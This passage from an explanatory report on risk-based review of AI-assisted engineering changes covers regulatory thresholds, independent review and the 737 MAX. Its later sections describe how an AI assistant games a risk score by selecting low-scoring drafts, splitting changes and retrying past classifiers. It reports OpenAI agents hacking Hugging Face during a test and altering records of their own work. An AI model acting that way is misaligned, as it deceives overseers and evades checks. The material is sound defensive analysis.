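Suppose an operator wants to service a backup cooling pump more often, which would put the pump out of action for an extra 1% of the year. Emergencies that need the pump happen about once in 50 years, and without it the remaining systems fail in one emergency out of 100. Ignoring any improvement in the pump's reliability, the added risk is:

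0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million per reactor-year

This falls in the middle row. If the reactor's total was 40 in a million, it would rise to 42, well below the limit of 100, so the NRC would consider the application. If the total was already 120 in a million, the same servicing plan would fail the test. A real assessment would include many more sequences, but the comparison would work the same way.

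The operator must also check the frequency of large early releases, accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety. The limits are ten times stricter than those for core damage. A pump that cools the core and a valve that seals the containment building could add equally to the risk of core damage, but the valve might still exceed the release limit because it affects how much material escapes.

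To be approved, a change that passes both tests must also comply with existing regulations, keep adequate safety margins and preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. The operator must then monitor the effects. The NRC acknowledges that it could have designed a more generous system, but it allows only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

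The guide describes the boundaries between the regions as "intentionally blurry", and the NRC reviews an application more closely as its result approaches a boundary. This makes sense for a regulator that reads the whole application. But when operators approve changes themselves, the NRC treats the limits as firm, and an operator that exceeds one has to apply for approval. The plant could do the same, using exact cut-offs for automatic decisions and giving outside reviewers some discretion.

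### Using the numbers to avoid outside review

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers only changes that already need NRC approval, so it doesn't determine which changes reach the agency. When the NRC last rewrote the eight criteria, in 1999, it did not let operators use probabilistic risk assessments to apply them. The July 2026 proposal would let operators use calculated risk to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions was no more than minimal, but the other six criteria would still apply.

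The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that advises the NRC, gives the proposed limits in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The increase in core damage frequency would have to be below 1 in 2 million per reactor-year, half the lowest boundary in the existing guide, and the total frequency would have to stay below 1 in 10,000.

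The limits are easier to compare as the extra time the backup pump could be out of action each year:

| Extra time out of action | Result on core damage frequency |
|---|---|
| Less than 22 hours | Within the proposed limit for self-approval |
| 22 to 44 hours | Needs approval if the operator relies on this calculation, but the increase is very small |
| 44 hours to 18 days | Needs approval, and total risk must be low enough |
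| More than 18 days | The NRC wouldn't normally consider it |

The limit on total risk matters because small increases add up. If the reactor's risk started at 40 in a million and each change added just under 0.5 in a million, about 120 changes would bring it to the limit of 100 in a million. The chemical plant has the same problem on a larger scale. If it released 9,877 proposals a year and each had a 1 in 1,600 chance of being hazardous, about six a year would be hazardous on average, even though every proposal met the cut-off. The plant therefore needs a limit on total expected harm as well as on each proposal.

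The NRC would require the operator to use a risk model that fully covers the proposed change and that the agency has already accepted in an earlier application. A similar rule would suit the plant, with a score exempting a proposal from outside review only if independent people have tested the scorer on that kind of proposal. For example, a score could not exempt a piping design if the scorer had been tested only on alarm settings.

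ACRS supports the change overall and considers that decades of peer review have made the risk models good enough. Its main concern is defence in depth and safety margins, which no model calculates. The draft guidance tells operators to document how they have maintained both, but gives few criteria for deciding whether they have. NRC staff currently check these judgments when they review an application, so the committee recommends that early audits of self-approved changes focus on these judgments.

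Operators may already have an alternative to the eight criteria. The NRC (2026) endorsed it in June 2026, subject to some clarifications, and it also uses risk estimates. The July proposal was probably still pending in October. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency called a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order that also led to the July proposal.

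Audits require qualified staff, but FedScoop reports that the NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and that one of its commissioners told Congress the losses included the most experienced people. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule due to take effect in February 2027 would also reduce the advisory committee's role. It would drop the language that allows licence amendments to be referred to the committee, although the NRC could still ask it for a particular review. If operators approve more changes themselves, the NRC's later checks become more important, and it may have fewer experienced people to make them. None of this shows that self-approval will make reactors less safe.

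### How independent the reviewer must be

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, makes the independence of the assessor depend on what is at stake. It grades each safety function by safety integrity level. A level 1 function that operators rarely need, such as an emergency shut-off, may fail in up to one emergency in ten. At level 4, the strictest, it may fail in no more than one in 10,000. The 2010 edition sets these minimum requirements for assessing the design of the system:

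| Safety integrity level | Who may assess the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person who did not work on it |
| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

Little experience with similar designs is another reason to choose the stricter option at levels 2 and 3. A shut-off system designed by an AI assistant could reasonably count as new, at least until the plant has used several. If the shut-off on the tank's inlet pump were level 2, an instrument engineer from the same department could assess a standard design, but an AI-generated design would go to another department.

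The table works only if someone has chosen the right level. If the project team rates the shut-off as level 1 when it should be level 3, it also weakens the review that might have found the mistake. Someone outside the team should check the level before the detailed design begins.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, uses a list of product types instead of a scale. It requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and for such systems built into machines. One example might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes too close. The manufacturer can't certify such a component itself, even if it follows a recognised technical standard. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must examine the design, check the individual machine or approve the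 company's quality system.

The main obligations apply from January 2027 under the regulation as adopted. The European Commission can amend the list of product types, so manufacturers should check the latest consolidated text. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned from data during development but does not change once on sale.

The provision applies based on what the component does, regardless of who designed it. It requires outside review of a guard that relies on a self-evolving model, even if human engineers designed it, but not of an ordinary mechanical guard designed by an AI assistant. The plant therefore needs its own rule for AI-generated designs.

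### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Official investigations traced how Boeing had rated the hazard and how MCAS changed during development.

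Aircraft makers rate how serious it would be if a function failed, and the rating limits how often the failure may occur. The limits for the three most serious ratings are about once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, once in 10 million for a hazardous one and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. Boeing tested this rating in a simulator but did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause the activation, so pilots in the test didn't face the additional warnings that the same fault would set off. The accident crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

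Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and limited each movement of the tail to about 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, it extended the function to lower speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The function's hazard rating remained "major" after these changes, although it could also activate repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel did not conclude that delegation itself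 was unsafe.

Those are the investigators' findings. Whether a higher rating would have prevented the crashes is a matter of interpretation, but there are good reasons to think it would have helped. US rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome, so a catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify a function that one faulty sensor could activate. A higher rating would probably also have drawn more attention from the FAA, making outside review of the design more likely.

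A simple rule could have exposed the problem by requiring the classification to be reopened whenever a function gains more power, operates in new conditions or loses a safeguard. The reviewers would also need a description of the whole current function. If they received only the latest edit, they might see a small change to a number and miss how much the function had grown since the original assessment.

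A US law passed in 2020 bars the FAA from delegating certain approvals for critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The tank alarm likewise depends on the assumption that operators can close the inlet valve in seven minutes. Outside reviewers should ask who measured that time and whether the operators were also dealing with other alarms.

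### Checking both the order and the customer

Companies that make DNA to order face a different problem, because whether a product is useful or dangerous can depend on who buys it. Their software compares each order with sequences from pathogens and toxins that raise safety concerns. If it flags an order, a trained biologist checks whether the match is a real concern, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones.

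If the concern remains, the company checks who the customer is, where they work and why they need the material. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. If the company still has concerns after these checks, it should refuse the order and may contact the authorities. A second person often reviews the decision.

This keeps hazard and permission separate, as the later Codex reviewer does with its two ratings. A sequence is just as hazardous when a respected customer orders it, and the customer may be dishonest even if the sequence looks harmless.

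AI design tools have made the first step, screening, harder. Screening software checks mainly for similarity to known sequences, but AI can design proteins with different sequences that might still work in a similar way. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that some screening tools missed many AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The tools' developers then updated them, and average detection rose to about 97% for the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so the study doesn't show how many would be harmful if made.

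Expert review can't catch an order that the software misses, because the expert never sees it. Checking every new customer partly helps, since those checks don't depend on the sequence. The plant has a similar weakness if it relies on resemblance to past accidents. An AI-generated pipe layout may look unlike any earlier failure because nobody has built anything like it, so unfamiliar designs need to trigger outside review automatically.

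### Who sets the tier, and who may lower it

The plant's decision table sets the minimum tier, and the assistant, the language-model reviewer, or any engineer can raise it. Lowering the tier requires stronger safeguards, because even an honest project team may underestimate the risk of a design it knows well.

The safest rule is to let only the outside reviewers return a proposal from their tier to the process engineer. The plant could pay them for a quick look before a full review. In the earlier table of scores, 50 proposals a year scored 70 or more, and 45 of them were hazardous. If a quick look costs 500 euros, checking all 50 would cost 25,000 euros. Returning the five harmless ones would save 100,000 euros in full outside reviews, less 2,500 euros for the process engineer's time.

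That is a net saving of 72,500 euros, but it depends on the quick look almost never returning a hazardous proposal to the engineer. Each such mistake would add an expected loss of 150,000 euros, because outside reviewers catch 95% of hazards and the engineer catches 80%. The plant would do better to skip the quick look and send all 50 proposals for full review, unless it had good evidence that the reviewers rarely made this mistake.

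The plant also needs to know when an old decision no longer applies. Suppose the tank alarm stays at 80%. The tank takes five minutes to fill from 90% to overflowing, so at the same rate it takes ten from 80%, and the operators have three minutes to spare. Two years later, the assistant proposes a new inlet pump that fills the tank 50% faster:

10 minutes / 1.5 = 6.7 minutes

The operators still need seven minutes, so the alarm now sounds too late, although nobody has changed it. A scorer that looks only at the pump could miss this. The plant should record the assumptions behind each safety device's approval, such as the filling rate and the operators' response time. A proposal that changes any of them would then automatically reopen the approval.

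Engineers should also reopen approvals when they get new evidence. If an operator takes nine minutes to close the valve during a drill, they should look again at every alarm designed around a seven-minute closing time. When the plant updates its scorer, it should rescore designs it hasn't yet built, starting with those approved without outside review.

An outside reviewer can still depend heavily on the project. A consultant whose next contract comes from the project manager has a reason to be agreeable. The plant's safety director could choose and pay the reviewers instead, and give them direct access to the drawings, the test results and the operators. The reviewers should also review a random sample of the proposals that were not sent to them, because otherwise the project team's classifications would determine everything they see.

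## Keeping people and AI systems from gaming the score

A project team has a reason to understate its design's risk whenever a threshold separates a cheap procedure from an expensive one. At the plant, a proposal that scores 71 goes to outside reviewers, who charge 20,000 euros, while one that scores 69 goes to the process engineer, whose review costs 500. Those scores correspond to almost the same hazard probability on the calibration curve fitted earlier, about 94% and 92%, but a team that lowers its score by two points saves 19,500 euros and probably some weeks of waiting.

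### Staying below an RPN of 100

Many organisations that use FMEA require action on every fault whose RPN reaches a fixed number. A common choice is 100, which the surface-guided radiotherapy team used. Benchmark Six Sigma's *Threshold RPN*, a discussion among quality practitioners, describes such thresholds as common but sometimes counterproductive.

Suppose an engineer rates a fault 7 for severity and 4 for occurrence but can't decide whether to rate it 3 or 4 for detection.

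7 × 4 × 4 = 112
7 × 4 × 3 = 84

If an engineer rates a fault 4, she has to redesign the part, but if she rates it 3, she can leave it alone. She can avoid the work without lying by choosing the lower rating whenever she is honestly unsure. Fewer faults will then score above 100, although no product has become safer.

The car industry's guidance advises against such thresholds. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), a manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, calls them "a practice that is not recommended" and suggests that the RPN shouldn't be the main way to assess risk. A machinery manual from AIAG (2012) repeats the advice. The FMEA standard from SAE, an engineering society, is milder and only plays down the threshold as the main reason for acting. A training table from the consultancy Quality-One tells teams that no RPN either requires action or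 excuses them from it.

These warnings don't include measurements, and figures on how often FMEA teams deliberately skew their ratings are hard to find. The industry's newer Action Priority table doesn't remove the temptation either, because one disputed rating can still determine whether a team has to act.

### Contracts just below a legal limit

Better evidence comes from public spending. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let public bodies choose which companies to invite to bid on contracts with an expected value below a new limit. Previously, they had to let any company bid on these contracts. Officials estimated the value themselves before bidding began, much as a team might rate its own design.

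Palguta and Pertold compared contract values before and after the reform. Values bunched just below the new limits only after the limits took effect. The bunching was clear in construction and services and less clear in goods. If it had come from an older habit, such as officials preferring round budgets, the earlier contracts would show the same cluster.

An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), describes the data in more detail. They cover over 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. The estimates of bunching were smaller when they included the years before the reform, so a study of only the later years would have exaggerated the problem.

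The draft also reports that manipulation tripled the chance that a company with untraceable owners won a contract just below a limit. This suggests that some officials were steering work to favoured companies. But officials could have stayed below the limit for other reasons, such as to save their organisation the cost of open bidding or themselves the effort.

Bunching may be limited to a minority. Tas (2019) examined procurement across the EU and found that 10% to 13% of authorities had a high probability of setting their estimates just below thresholds. Their contracts below the thresholds cost 18% to 28% more on average. The plant should check each team separately, because one team's bunching could disappear in the plant's totals. Neither study shows how strongly the plant's engineers would respond to a threshold, since the officials were handling contracts, not safety reviews.

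### A bunching test for the plant

To test for bunching, the plant has to estimate how many proposals would score near the threshold if it didn't influence anyone. FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement* (2015) describes how researchers did this for Italian contracts. They drew a smooth curve through the number of contracts in each band, leaving out the bands closest to the threshold, and compared the curve's prediction for those bands with the actual numbers.

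Suppose the plant pools five years of scores around its upper threshold of 70, and the curve predicts about 40 proposals in each band.

| Score | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 40 | 95 |
| 70–74 | 40 | 12 |

The count in a band that averages 40 would rarely fall outside the range from 21 to 59 by chance, so both counts call for an inquiry. The plant could notice the pattern after one year instead of five. At the same rate, a single year would have about 19 proposals just below the threshold and two just above. If each proposal were equally likely to fall on either side, a split that lopsided towards the lower band would happen about once in 9,000 years.

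The lower band has 55 extra proposals, but the upper band is missing only 28, so at least 27 must have come from somewhere else. Some may have started with scores of 75 or more, and others may be parts of larger changes that someone split up.

The smooth curve wouldn't work well for RPNs, which are unevenly distributed even when every rating is honest. Only nine combinations of ratings give an RPN from 110 to 119, while 43 give one from 120 to 129. Comparing the scores with those from before the threshold existed, as Palguta and Pertold did with contract values, is safer. The plant will have earlier scores if it records some for a trial period before acting on them.

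Bunching can also have innocent causes. A team whose design scores 74 may add a relief valve and resubmit it at 68, as the plant wants. Meta's trial of extra reviewers also left it unclear whether lower scores meant safer changes. A common type of job might happen to score 67 every time. Teams may also drop designs that score just above 70 because they can't wait for outside review, which would reduce the number of scores just above 70 without adding any just below it.

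The plant can compare the first and last versions of proposals that scored just below the threshold. If the final drawing adds a relief valve, the lower score is probably deserved, but if only the description or a rating changed, someone should ask why.

Suppose 28 proposals moved below the threshold without becoming safer. According to the calibration curve, about 26 of them would be hazardous. Sending a hazard to the process engineer instead of outside reviewers adds 150,000 euros in expected loss. The plant would save 546,000 euros in review costs but take on about 3.9 million euros in expected losses.

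### One large change in several small pieces

Raising the tank alarm from 80% to 90% in a single change scored 55. The plant's assistant could instead propose five increases of two percentage points each. If each increase scored 15, all five would go live with only a log entry.

The tank fills by two percentage points a minute, and the operators need seven minutes to close the valve, so the alarm can't safely be set higher than 86%. The first three steps stay within that limit, but the fourth, from 86% to 88%, exceeds it. A scorer that compares only those two settings registers the same small change as it did for the first step.

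Splitting a change is often good practice, because small changes are easier for reviewers to understand and for engineers to reverse. It becomes a problem when the scorer assesses each piece in isolation, because a scorer that considers the size of a change, as Meta's does, will tend to give the pieces lower scores than the whole.

To deal with projects being split into smaller contracts, Czech procurement law requires officials to estimate the value of the whole project, even if several contractors will share the work. Under Anthropic's narrower rule for its coding agent, a classifier evaluates a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates what the program does.

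The plant should score the cumulative change from the last design a qualified person reviewed to the proposed one. The third step of the alarm change would then count as a rise from 80% to 86%, and the fourth as a rise from 80% to 88%. Only a human review, not an automatic release, would reset the starting point.

The scorer has to rate the combined change afresh rather than add up the scores of its pieces. Five steps at 15 points each total 75, whether together they make a dangerous change or only correct five labels on the same tank. A time limit such as "all changes within 30 days" is also weaker, since the same steps would be just as dangerous spread over a year.

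The pieces of a change can also affect different equipment. One proposal might raise the alarm setpoint slightly, and another might install a slightly faster pump. Both reduce the time operators have to respond, so the plant can connect them through the assumptions it recorded when it approved the alarm.

### Selecting designs by their scores

An AI system can distort a score without intending to deceive. Suppose the plant's assistant drafts 20 versions of a pipe layout and submits the one with the lowest score. That version is likely to be safer than the average draft, but because the scorer makes mistakes, it is also likely to be one whose risk the scorer underestimated.

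A simple model shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the drafts' real risk on the plant's scale averages 80, with a standard deviation of 6, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 8. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10. If they follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 20 scores averages 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. Real differences between the drafts account for only 6² / 10² = 36% of that drop.

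Score of the chosen draft: 80 − 18.7 = 61
Its real risk: 80 − (0.36 × 18.7) = 73

The layout should have gone to outside review, but because of its score it goes to the process engineer. If there were only one draft, the scorer's errors would be as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Scoring each draft several times would remove only the errors that vary between runs, so the assistant would still favour designs whose dangers the scorer always overlooks.

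Training an assistant to earn low scores repeats this selection thousands of times, and the resulting habits carry over to every later proposal. The training rewards anything that lowers the score, whether it makes the design safer or exploits a gap in what the scorer checks. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The plant's calibration curve would still describe the old assistant's proposals, so a proposal from the new assistant that scores 20 could have a much higher hazard rate than the curve indicates.

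The plant could have the same problem without training anything. If it tried ten assistants and bought the one with the lowest average score, it might get the safest assistant or the one whose mistakes the scorer was worst at detecting.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, though they don't say how many it has found. One reason they give for keeping the reviewer separate is that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval check as another obstacle.

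In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Mistakes in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible to solve as intended.

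The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. That figure is approximate because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

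The agents were taking a hacking test and had the skills for it, so the incident can't show how often a design assistant would interfere with a risk score. But it gives the plant a reason to avoid giving the assistant impossible instructions. If the process engineer asks for fewer nuisance alarms but forbids any change to the alarm level, the pump or the filling procedure, the assistant should be able to answer that it has no acceptable design. The plant should also keep its records where the assistant can't edit them.

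### How many attempts to allow

An assistant that can resubmit a refused proposal gets several chances to benefit from a reviewer's mistake. If each attempt is independent and has a 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is:

1 − 0.83⁵ = 61%

If a check misses 17% of unauthorised actions and attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of three attempts is 43%. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate for unauthorised actions by its coding agent. In later tests with other cases, it measured miss rates of 11% and 7%, which would lower the chance to about 30% and 20%.

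| Attempts | 7% miss rate | 11% miss rate | 17% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 43% |
| 5 | 30% | 44% | 61% |
| 20 | 77% | 90% | 98% |

Claude Code has limits of three blocked actions in a row and 20 in total, and users can't change them, according to Anthropic's documentation. The total limit covers blocked actions scattered through a long session. OpenAI's Codex has similar limits and interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

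When Claude Code reaches a limit and asks the user to step in, auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. This is a weak safeguard if the user approves actions as readily as the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. In unattended runs, Claude Code used to stop when it reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so the limits no longer cap the number of attempts. The plant should end an unattended run at the limit and leave the proposal for the process engineer.

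#### Why attempts aren't independent

The 61% figure assumes that the reviews are independent, which is rarely true. If Anthropic's classifier has misclassified something the user said as permission, and the message is still in the record, it may make the same error on every attempt. In the extreme case, 17% of hazardous proposals would always pass and the rest never would, so the pass rate after five attempts would still be 17%.

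Retries can also be more dangerous than the formula implies, because both companies return a reason with each refusal and the agent can revise its proposal in response. If the chance of passing rose from 17% to 25% and then 35%, the agent would have a 60% chance of passing within three attempts instead of 43%.

The reason for the refusal often helps the agent find a safer way to continue. OpenAI tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result, and to continue only with a materially safer alternative.

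False alarms aren't independent either. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Three blocks in a row are therefore a good reason for a person to look, but they don't prove that the assistant is misbehaving.

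The plant should count attempts by purpose, so that a third version of the alarm change counts as a third attempt even if its wording is new. The engineer should see the earlier versions and the reasons for refusing them.

### Removing the reward for a low score

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding low scores. The plant shouldn't pay bonuses for them, rank teams by the share of proposals that skip review, or use the score to train the assistant. A low score would still save time, but the plant can make outside reviews faster and pay for them from a central budget, so that teams lose less by scoring honestly.

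Random audits help if teams can't predict them. Suppose the plant audits one in ten of the proposals just below 70, and an audit always reveals a manipulated score. A team that saves 19,500 euros by manipulating a score would gain on average unless the penalty for being caught exceeded 195,000 euros. Few plants would impose a penalty that large, so one audit in ten probably isn't enough at this threshold.

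The plant could instead make the threshold less abrupt by randomly sending some proposals that score below 70 to outside review. If the chance of review rose by five percentage points for every point above 50, a proposal that scored 69 would have a 95% chance. Lowering a score from 71 to 69 would then save only 975 euros on average. The plant would need about 17 more outside reviews a year, at an extra cost of roughly 330,000 euros. For million-euro hazards, outside review is worth its cost when a proposal has more than a 13% chance of being hazardous, and proposals in this range have at least a 44% chance. The program should make the random draw once for each proposal and keep the result for later versions, because otherwise a team could resubmit until its proposal avoided outside review.

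The plant should log every version of a proposal, its score, who or what changed it, and why, so that it can see how a score fell. It could also keep a proposal in the highest tier that any version has reached until an engineer confirms that the design itself has improved. Without that confirmation, random variation would push proposals into higher tiers. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5, the highest of four scores for an unchanged design will, on average, be about five points above the design's mean score.

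The assistant must not be able to change the log or approve its own work. Claude Code's classifier blocks several actions of this kind by default, including edits to session transcripts and attempts by the agent to approve its own code changes. The plant can protect its log more reliably by denying the assistant write access, because that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

Separating the scorer from the assistant keeps the assistant from grading its own work and lets the plant test the scorer independently. But separation won't prevent gaming if the plant also uses the score to train the assistant or select designs. The plant would then need a second scorer, built differently, whose results never reach the assistant or the project teams. If average scores from the first scorer fell from 40 to 25 while those from the second stayed at 40, the designs probably wouldn't have become much safer.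 The second scorer is useful only as long as nobody selects designs by its results, so the plant should use it only for checking and not average the two scores.
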